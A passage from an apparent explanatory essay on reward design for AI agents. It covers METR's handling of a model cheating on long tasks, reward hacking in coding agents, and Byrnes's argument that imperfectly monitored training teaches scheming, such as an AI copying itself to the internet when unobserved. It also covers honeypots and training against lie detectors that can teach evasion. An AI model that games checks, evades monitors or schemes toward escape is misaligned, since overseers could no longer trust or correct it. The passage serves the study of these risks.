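| Failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Estimate lies beyond the range METR considers reliable |

An invented example shows how much the rule for scoring cheating can matter. Suppose the model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30 percent (3 out of 10). If METR discards the five attempts that involved cheating, the rate is 60 percent (3 out of 5). If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80 percent (8 out of 10). Tasks of this length are beyond the model's 50 percent horizon under the first rule but within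 it under the other two.

Counting cheating as success measures how often the model satisfies the checker. Counting it as failure measures how often the model did the task as instructed, but may underestimate what the model could have done if it had tried honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts avoids classifying them as either, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

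METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallows. The number of cases counted as cheating therefore depends partly on what the instructions disallow, and METR believes their exact wording can also influence how often a model cheats. METR found a higher cheating rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

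Counting detected cheating as success is clearly wrong in a reinforcement program, because the reward would teach the agent to cheat again. The obvious alternative is to count it as failure, but METR warns that future models with fewer visible faults may have learned to evade detection.

### Remedies outside the agent

A designer who finds reward hacking can improve what the program observes without inspecting the controller's internal states. Each remedy would have caught the robot hand's reward hacking, for example, but would miss other problems.

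Extra viewpoints help most when they have different blind spots. A second camera at the side of the table would show the hand and the ball more than 20 centimetres apart, but it would not show whether the fingers were gripping the ball or only touching it, because neither camera records force. If each of two cameras misses 10 percent of false grasps, both will miss only 1 percent if their misses are independent, but 10 percent if they share the same blind spot. Tests and maintainers work well together because a maintainer can notice faults that nobody wrote a test for.

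**Held-out tests.** The designer can put the ball in positions that never came up in training, just as SpecBench combines features that the visible tests check separately. But held-out tests can share the weaknesses of the visible ones. In *EvilGenie*, where the held-out tests were a random sample of the original tests, Gabor and colleagues found three solutions by Claude Code that passed every visible and held-out test but did not solve the problem in general. They also found honest solutions that failed a single held-out test because the code was too slow or overlooked an unusual case, so a failed test is a reason to look at the solution, not proof of cheating. If the designer retrains the agent until it passes the held-out tests, those tests become part of the training and the designer needs new ones.

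The program could check the state of the world by requiring the hand to put the ball on a scale at the other end of the table, and giving the reward only when the scale registers the ball's weight. A hand that blocks the camera's view would earn nothing. But the hand would also earn the reward if it knocked the ball across the table onto the scale, hitting everything in the way. A correct result doesn't show how the agent achieved it. Code that the agent copied, for example, may be identical to the reference solution and pass every test of the finished program.

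Catching copying requires looking at the agent's actions as well as the result. This still means judging from outside, because reading a log of the files an agent opened and the commands it ran requires no access to its network. Luo and colleagues had language models read such logs. To check the models' verdicts, two of the researchers labelled 39 attempts themselves. They agreed on 31, and the models gave the same label in all 31. That is encouraging, but it leaves out the eight attempts on which the researchers disagreed, which are probably the hardest to judge. One researcher was also consistently harsher than the other.

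After closing a loophole, the designer has to test the agent in fresh attempts, not just confirm that the old trick fails, because the agent may find another way to the same reward. Luo and colleagues repaired one task so that the recorded route to a protected answer no longer worked, but one of seven fresh attempts still reached the answer by a different route. After they closed that route too, no later attempt reached the answer.

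Fresh attempts also show whether the task is still possible once a shortcut is blocked. In another task, an agent had to reconstruct a technical description of an industrial robot from its geometry. Three models passed by retrieving an existing description from the internet. Luo and colleagues then blocked network access and gave each model three new attempts. Eight of the nine attempts failed. In the other, Fable 5 worked out the robot's joints from the supplied shapes and received full marks.

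## When to reward what happens inside the agent

Side cameras, held-out tests and action logs give a reinforcement program more to observe, but they still leave gaps. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, argues that such gaps would be disastrous in the training of much more capable AI. He calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible actions, behaviour or the state of the world. A video game score fits this definition, and so does a reward model trained on human ratings, because its input is only the AI's text and not the activity of the network that produced it.

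### How punishment can teach concealment

Suppose the shortest way to the lamp crosses a rug, and the designer wants the light-seeking robot to go round the rug. The robot earns 1 for going round and 2 for crossing, because crossing gets it there sooner. If the ceiling camera records the crossing, the robot earns −5 instead. The camera works in 90 of 100 runs, and the robot can detect a small light that shows whether the camera is on.

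| Policy | 90 runs with the camera on | 10 runs with the camera off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go round | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Always cross | −450 | 20 | −430 |
| Cross only when the camera is off | 90 | 20 | 110 |

The designer meant to punish crossing the rug, but the program punishes it only when the camera is on. If the camera works in 99 runs, the difference is smaller but remains, because always going round earns 100 and crossing only when the camera is off earns 101.

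Byrnes's argument for advanced AI has the same structure, with lying and stealing in place of the rug:

1. Reinforcement learning tends to produce agents that score highly on their reward function.
2. An agent can learn a rule only by sometimes breaking it, and no trainer will catch every breach, especially the borderline ones.
3. Training therefore rewards "follow the rules" inconsistently and "follow the rules unless you can get away with breaking them" consistently. Over time the agent learns the version with the exception.
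4. A capable agent generalises from small undetected breaches to large ones. An AI in a laboratory might, for example, copy itself to the internet if it could do so unnoticed. The copy could gather money and computing power, which would help with almost any goal, from winning video games to writing a good scientific paper.
5. Until it has such an opportunity, the AI acts cooperatively, because open misbehaviour brings punishment.

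He calls this combination "scheming". An AI that never finds a safe opportunity still counts as a schemer, so his conclusion is about what the AI would do if it could, and leaves open whether anyone could stop it. He also concedes that the basic argument isn't conclusive, since learning algorithms often fail to find the policy with the highest reward.

The argument is mainly about "brain-like AGI", a type of AI that nobody has built yet. It would use learning methods similar to the brain's to invent technologies and run complex projects, and Byrnes expects it to plan with a learned model of the world. He extends the argument to future language models if their competence comes overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning. In 2025 he thought existing models still got most of their competence from pretraining, in which a network learns to predict text.

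### Honeypots, prisoners and scones

The most direct reply is to set traps, known as honeypots. Developers could stage an apparent chance to escape and punish the AI for taking it. Byrnes doesn't dispute that an AI that can't tell traps from real opportunities might then avoid both, but he denies that the punishment would remove its desire to escape.

He compares the AI to a prisoner whom the guards have caught and harshly punished after several escape attempts. If a riot later leaves the guards dead, the door open and a bus waiting to drive to a country that won't extradite him, the prisoner will escape. In another analogy, someone who likes good scones buys a bad one. They learn that this scone was bad, but they still like good scones and get better at recognising them. Likewise, an AI that falls for a honeypot would learn that this kind of rule-breaking gets caught.

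The prison analogy, which Byrnes added in December 2025, is less convincing than it looks because the prisoner wanted freedom before anyone punished him. His case shows that punishment can leave an existing desire intact, but not that training would create the desire, which the third and fourth steps are meant to show. The scone analogy is more relevant because it concerns how a learner sorts its experiences, but a learner needs experience of both kinds to sort them. If the camera recorded every crossing of the rug during training, "keep off the rug" and "keep off the rug on camera" would fit the rewards equally well, and the robot could learn either. Byrnes answers that perfect detection is impossible for the full range of misbehaviour, which includes flattery and leaving out awkward facts.

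### Other objections

Byrnes argues that agents already learn rules with exceptions when the exceptions earn more reward. In Pac-Man, for instance, an agent can learn to avoid the ghosts except when they turn blue. The robot has a similar incentive to learn about the camera, because doing so earns it 10 extra points in every 100 runs. Byrnes is replying to people who expect training to favour "follow the rules" because it is the simpler lesson.

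A larger set of labelled examples of good and bad behaviour doesn't reassure him either. An AI that can fool a person can fool a classifier trained on people's labels, and classifiers often give strange results on unfamiliar inputs. Developers could penalise unfamiliar behaviour, but that would also penalise original ideas.

Another proposal, MONA, rewards each step according to an overseer's judgement of it and ignores the step's later consequences. An AI trained this way gets no reward for seizing power that would only benefit it months later. Byrnes rejects the proposal mainly because he thinks the resulting AI would not be capable enough. He similarly objects to keeping AI ignorant of its own situation, because he thinks it would then be too weak to help protect the world from other AIs.

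The best evidence against Byrnes in 2025 was that companies had trained many language models on human ratings without producing any that seemed intent on escape. He replied that this training adds little capability and changes the network only within limits, so errors in the reward lead to harmless oddities. He was less confident about training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, which had often produced models that lied and cheated. AI companies have an incentive to fix such behaviour, but he expected them to fix only the lies they noticed.

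### Rohin Shah's comments and the limits of the argument

The remaining objection comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who hoped for a reward function that becomes smarter along with the agent. Byrnes took this to mean that AI assistants would help catch misbehaviour, and objected that the assistants would not be perfect. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that the assistants only need to be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit their mistakes.

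The rug shows why this matters. Suppose the designer hides the camera's light, so that the robot can only estimate the probability *q* that the camera is off. Crossing then earns on average

2*q* − 5(1 − *q*) = 7*q* − 5

Crossing earns more on average than the 1 for going round only if *q* is above 6/7, or about 86 percent. If the robot knows only that the camera fails in 10 runs out of 100, *q* is 0.1 and crossing earns an average of −4.3. The camera misses as many crossings as before, but the robot now does best by always going round. The third step of Byrnes's argument therefore requires an agent that can predict when its supervisor will make mistakes. A very capable AI might be able to do this, but Rohin Shah complained that Byrnes assumed near-perfect abilities in the hostile AI and flaws in the helpful ones.

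He also pointed out that training rewards only behaviour that produces results within a limited time. Since that time was short in practice, secret power-seeking would rarely be rewarded, so he thought the conclusion should be that scheming might happen, not that it must. Byrnes answered that how far ahead a planner looks isn't tied to its training, and gave the example of his ten-year-old child, who has a 30-year career plan.

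In response to the comments, Byrnes gave less weight to a passage on how flattery gradually turns into manipulation and then mind control, conceding that AI assistants might stop an AI from going far in that direction. He also moved a minor point about short-term training to a footnote. He kept the conclusion, and compared the AI to a small boy who enjoys climbing and says he would like to go to outer space. An adult could easily keep the boy out of a rocket, but could only keep him from wanting to go by never letting him climb.

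A different commenter asked whether the argument applies equally to a reward based on the agent's internal states. If the inner signal is imperfect, the agent could learn to break rules without triggering it. Byrnes partly agreed. He also admitted that the post doesn't explain exactly how his pessimistic argument would fail for non-behaviourist rewards, and called this the post's main unsatisfying aspect. The argument is therefore at most a reason to look for other kinds of reward, and doesn't assure us that any particular inner reward would be safer.

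### Curiosity bonuses

Byrnes's example from existing machine learning is curiosity, a bonus for reaching situations that the agent can't yet predict. The agent has a model that predicts its next sensor readings from its current readings, *s*, and its action, *a*. If the prediction is *f*(*s*, *a*) and the sensors then report *s′*, a common form of the bonus is

*r* = ‖*f*(*s*, *a*) − *s′*‖²

The bonus is the sum of the squared errors in the robot's sensor predictions. If the robot predicts light readings of 30 and 40 but gets 33 and 44, the bonus is 3² + 4², or 25. Once its model has learned a corner of the room, the bonus there falls to 0 and the robot can get a larger bonus elsewhere. Such a bonus helps most when the reward for the task is rare, as in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must do many things correctly before scoring.

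The bonus depends on a variable inside the robot's controller, so two robots can make the same move to the same place and receive different rewards because one predicted the outcome better.

Its best-known failure involves a noisy television. Suppose a screen in the room is randomly black (0) or white (1) at every step. The best possible prediction is 0.5, so the bonus is always 0.5², or 0.25. With a discount factor of 0.9, watching forever gives a discounted total of 0.25 / (1 − 0.9), or 2.5. An unexplored room might give a bonus of 1 that halves at each step as the model learns. Its discounted total is only 1 / (1 − 0.45), or 1.82, so the robot stays in front of the television.

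One remedy is to reward the agent for reducing its prediction error instead of for the error itself. Watching a television that shows random pictures then earns no reward, because the agent's predictions never improve. Rewarding predictive information, which Zahedi and colleagues studied, also gives no reward for random pictures, since one picture doesn't help predict the next.

For a robot in a room, the designer can often get much of the benefit of rewarding internal states by rewarding observable behaviour instead. The program divides the floor into squares, uses a camera to count the robot's visits to each, and gives a reward of 1/√*n* on the *n*th visit, which is 1 for the first visit, 0.5 for the fourth and 0.1 for the hundredth. This method works with any controller, but it would reward the robot for covering a large empty floor square by square, even if the robot could predict every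 sensor reading in advance.

Curiosity also doesn't address the problem of scheming. Byrnes thinks it makes AI harder to align with its designers' intentions.

### Rewards for what an agent believes

In a partially observed problem, the agent's sensors don't reveal the whole state, so it has to act on a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state. Suppose the lamp is behind one of two doors, and the robot has to find out which. Each time it looks for light under the doors, its reading points to the correct one with probability 0.8. If *b* is the probability that the lamp is behind the left door, the uncertainty in bits is

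H(*b*) = −*b* log₂ *b* − (1 − *b*) log₂(1 − *b*)

The robot starts with *b* at 0.5 and an uncertainty of 1 bit. A reading that points left raises *b* to 0.8 and lowers the uncertainty to 0.72. A second reading that points left raises *b* to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94, and lowers the uncertainty to 0.32. A belief-dependent reward could equal each reduction in uncertainty, here 0.28 and then 0.40. If the readings had disagreed, *b* would have returned to 0.5 and the robot would have lost the 0.28 it gained from the first.

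The program can calculate *b* itself from the sensor readings, provided the designer knows how reliable the sensor is. It therefore doesn't have to look inside the controller, even though this sounds like a reward for an inner state. The belief is then part of the program's own record, like the state of a reward machine, and remains there if the controller is replaced.

Paying for the controller's own estimate is much riskier. A controller that sets its estimate to 1 without looking under either door removes all the uncertainty at once and collects the full bit. To prevent this, the program can open the doors afterwards and pay the logarithm of the probability that the robot gave to the correct one. If the evidence supports a probability of 0.8, reporting 0.8 earns

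0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 = −0.72

on average, while reporting 0.99 earns −1.34. Exaggeration no longer pays. The robot can show its estimate on a display, so this version needs no access to the controller either. It does need somebody to open the doors, which is easy for a lamp and much harder when the question is whether a medical diagnosis was right.

### Human social drives as inner rewards

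In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes takes human compassion as evidence that better reward functions are possible. People often care about those who are far away and could never reward or punish them. He attributes this to innate rewards that respond to thoughts as well as events. For example, someone who realises an hour later that a confusing remark was a compliment feels pleased, although nothing around them has changed.

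His *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) divides the brain into a learning part, which includes the cortex, and an innate part, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem and whose circuits the genes specify. The innate part supplies something like a reward function, which makes pain bad and makes food good when one is hungry. But the learning part represents an idea such as "my friend is suffering" as an unlabelled pattern of activity, so the brain needs some way to connect that pattern to an innate reaction.

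A simpler example is a large spider. The genes can build a detector for a spider in view, but not for the knowledge that one is hiding nearby. If only the sight of a spider triggered punishment, a person could end the punishment by closing their eyes, and would learn that hidden spiders are harmless. Byrnes proposes that a learned predictor sits between the thoughts and the reward. For social drives, it would work roughly as follows:

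1. Innate circuits detect a person who is actually present, from a face, a voice or a touch.
2. While they do, the predictor learns which patterns of thought go with people and their feelings.
3. When nobody is present, the predictor stops learning but continues to respond to thoughts.
4. The thought of an absent friend in pain therefore still causes real displeasure, and experience alone at home doesn't erase the connection.

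The most useful idea for an engineer is the third step, that an inner detector should learn only when reliable labels are available and stay fixed otherwise. With an external reward, the agent could instead learn that harming an absent person brings no penalty.

The account is still speculative, and Byrnes describes it in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* as a set of hypotheses that need more experimental data. People still lie and steal when they expect to get away with it, so human drives at best make such behaviour less common. A copied drive might also generalise differently in a machine. Byrnes raises the possibility of an AI that feels compassion for other AIs but is indifferent to people.

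### Training with readouts of a network's activations

Engineers can already turn activations into rewards, though for narrower purposes. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to reduce false claims by Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. They drew their prompts from about 20,000 questions on subjects such as biology, law and history. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out factual claims in the answers, checked them on the web and labelled them. The researchers then trained the probes to predict these labels from Gemma's activations.

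During reinforcement learning, one pair of probes flagged claims that were probably false. The model could then maintain, retract or correct each claim, and other probes rated how well a retraction or correction resolved the error. The reward was this rating multiplied by scores for legibility and relevance. Computing the probe rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search as the judge would have cost about $344,064, or 90 times as much.

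The full system reduced false claims by 58 percent. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims unaided. Another 13 came from the corrections themselves, and 35 came from the effect those corrections had on the rest of the answer when they were inserted while the model was still writing it. The 58 percent figure also depends on choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction. The trained model made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so it did not reduce false claims simply by saying less. Gemini supplied the training labels and also judged the results, so any systematic errors it makes could affect both, although the researchers checked samples by hand.

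The probes that gave the rewards read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, not those of the model being trained. The frozen copy processed the trained model's text, so the reward depended only on text that anyone could see, which makes it behaviourist by Byrnes's definition. The same frozen copy can also judge text from a successor with a different architecture. But it can't detect an intention that leaves no trace in the text, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether inner rewards can prevent scheming.

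Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, describe a way to subtract an unwanted trait from a reward. If *r* is the ordinary reward for a response and *s* is a score for the trait, read from a model's activations, the corrected reward is

*r′* = *r* − λ*s*

where λ sets the strength of the correction. The effect follows from a standard result about this kind of training. In the ideal case, the probability of each response becomes proportional to its original probability multiplied by exp(*r*/β), where a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. Suppose a plain answer and a flattering one are equally likely at first, raters give the flattering one 1 extra point, and β is 0.5. Training multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(2), or 7.4, so the model flatters 88 percent of the time. If *s* is 1 for the flattering answer and 0 for the plain one, setting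 λ to 1 brings the share back to 50 percent. Setting it to 2 lowers the share to 12 percent. The designer therefore has to decide whether to stop rewarding flattery or to punish it.

To test this and three other methods, Bhalla and colleagues planted traits such as overconfidence, formality and cheerfulness in Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. They altered the training data for 5 percent of the prompts so that the preferred answers showed the trait. Subtracting the score substantially reduced the planted traits, some more than others. The test was favourable because the researchers knew which trait to look for and could build a separate dataset to locate it in the activations.

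A program can also use a probe to monitor for reward hacking. In the coding experiments of *Steering RL Training*, a Qwen model learned to exploit its tests in every run within about 80 to 100 steps, and did so 79 percent of the time in evaluation. The study compares penalizing flagged attempts with screening them out of the learning update. When a monitor wrongly flags an honest solution, a penalty teaches the model to avoid that solution, while screening only wastes the attempt. The study's monitors were the true labels, the same labels with errors added, a probe and a language model judge, so a designer can compare the probe with monitors that read no activations.

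### What the reward does to a detector

The main reason to keep an inner signal out of the reward is that training on a detector stops it from being an independent check. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of a model's deceptive answers and has no false alarms. If it flags 90 answers out of 1,000, the developers can estimate that about 100 were deceptive. If they then train the model against the detector and the flags fall to 0, the same calculation gives 0 deceptive answers, but it uses a detection rate measured before training. The model may have become honest, or its remaining deceptive answers may be ones the detector misses.

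In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that training with a lie detector can make a model honest or teach it to evade the detector. They used about 65,000 prompts, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one, and let a detector that read activations influence which answer simulated raters preferred. They consider such training safest when the detector catches more than 90 percent of lies, the model learns from a fixed set of answers instead of exploring its own, and training keeps it close to an honest reference model. They also recommend a separate monitor that isn't used for labelling. When the model learned from fixed answers, fewer than 25 percent of its answers were deceptive at realistic detection rates. The experiments used a single dataset and models with at most 8 billion parameters, and they say it is unclear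 whether the approach would work for much larger models.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* also warns that researchers have a limited understanding of how to use monitors in training. It provides three environments for studying this, including a coding task and a medical chat where the model can earn reward through flattery.

A readout can still be useful if it is not part of the reward. Before training, Bhalla and colleagues used activations to look for traits that distinguished preferred answers from rejected ones in a widely used preference dataset. They found that training on these data made a model easier to persuade to break its safety rules. A developer who learns this can repair the data and still reward only behaviour. The readout then stays largely independent of training, unless the developer keeps repairing the data and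 retraining until the readout looks clean. In that case it has become part of the training, as held-out tests do when an agent must eventually pass them.

### Chain of thought

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. Anyone with access can read it, so a reward for its contents would count as behaviourist. But the text also works much like the robot's memory bit, because each new word depends on the words before it. A model solving a long calculation can write down an intermediate result and use it several lines later.

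Rewarding a model's chain of thought has the same drawbacks as rewarding the memory bit. If a grader gives an extra point for the words "let me check that", the model can earn the point without checking anything. The text also loses value as evidence. Earlier work at OpenAI, which Cundy and Gleave discuss, found that training against a monitor of the chain of thought can make the text less revealing.

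OpenAI stated in September 2026 that automated graders do not have access to the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. This removes the direct incentive to write reasoning that a grader would score highly. Training still affects the reasoning, because a reward for a correct answer also reinforces the reasoning that came before it. This favours reasoning that helps produce rewarded answers, regardless of how it reads.

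The policy also has a drawback, because a grader that sees only a wrong final number can't give credit for a sound method with one arithmetic error. If the designer needs to judge the method, the task can ask for an explanation as part of the answer, and the grader can check each step. The explanation may differ from the reasoning that led to the answer, but it can still be compared with the chain of thought.

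### Deciding whether to use an inner reward

Many failures that seem to call for an inner reward have a remedy outside the agent:

| Failure | What an outside reward can do | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| The robot misbehaves where the camera can't see | Add a camera, or make checks unpredictable | Places and times that nobody can check |
| The agent rarely finds the task reward | Count visits or reward progress | Novelty that depends on what the agent can already predict |
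| The agent claims more certainty than it has | Score its stated probabilities against the truth | Questions whose answers nobody can find out |
| The agent gets the right answer by a bad method | Test it on new problems and read its action log | Methods that differ only in situations nobody has tested |
| The agent behaves well only while observed | Hide which situations are under observation | An agent that can reliably tell anyway |

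The last row is Byrnes's case, and no outside reward can deal with it if the agent really can tell. An inner reward could help only if its detector recognised the intention itself, in situations where the developers have no behaviour to compare it with. The decision can then go in this order:

1. **Look for an outside variable.** If a second observer could have noticed the failure with a better instrument, buy the instrument.
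2. **Use an inner readout as a check before using it as a reward.** The developers still have to fit it again for each new network, but they keep a source of evidence that training hasn't acted on.
3. **If the readout must enter the reward, consider a frozen judge.** It can read the output of successive models without refitting. However, it judges only what they write, and it may not recognise the mistakes of a model that knows more than it does.
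4. **If the reward must read the agent's own activations, plan for repeated checks.** The developers need fresh labels during the run too, and people who understand the network to check the readout.
5. **Keep other evidence out of the reward.** This should include a measure of success on the whole task and a detector built from different labels, because two probes that learned from the same labels may miss the same lies.
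6. **Train a second agent without the inner reward.** If it does equally well on the evidence kept out of training, leave the inner reward out.
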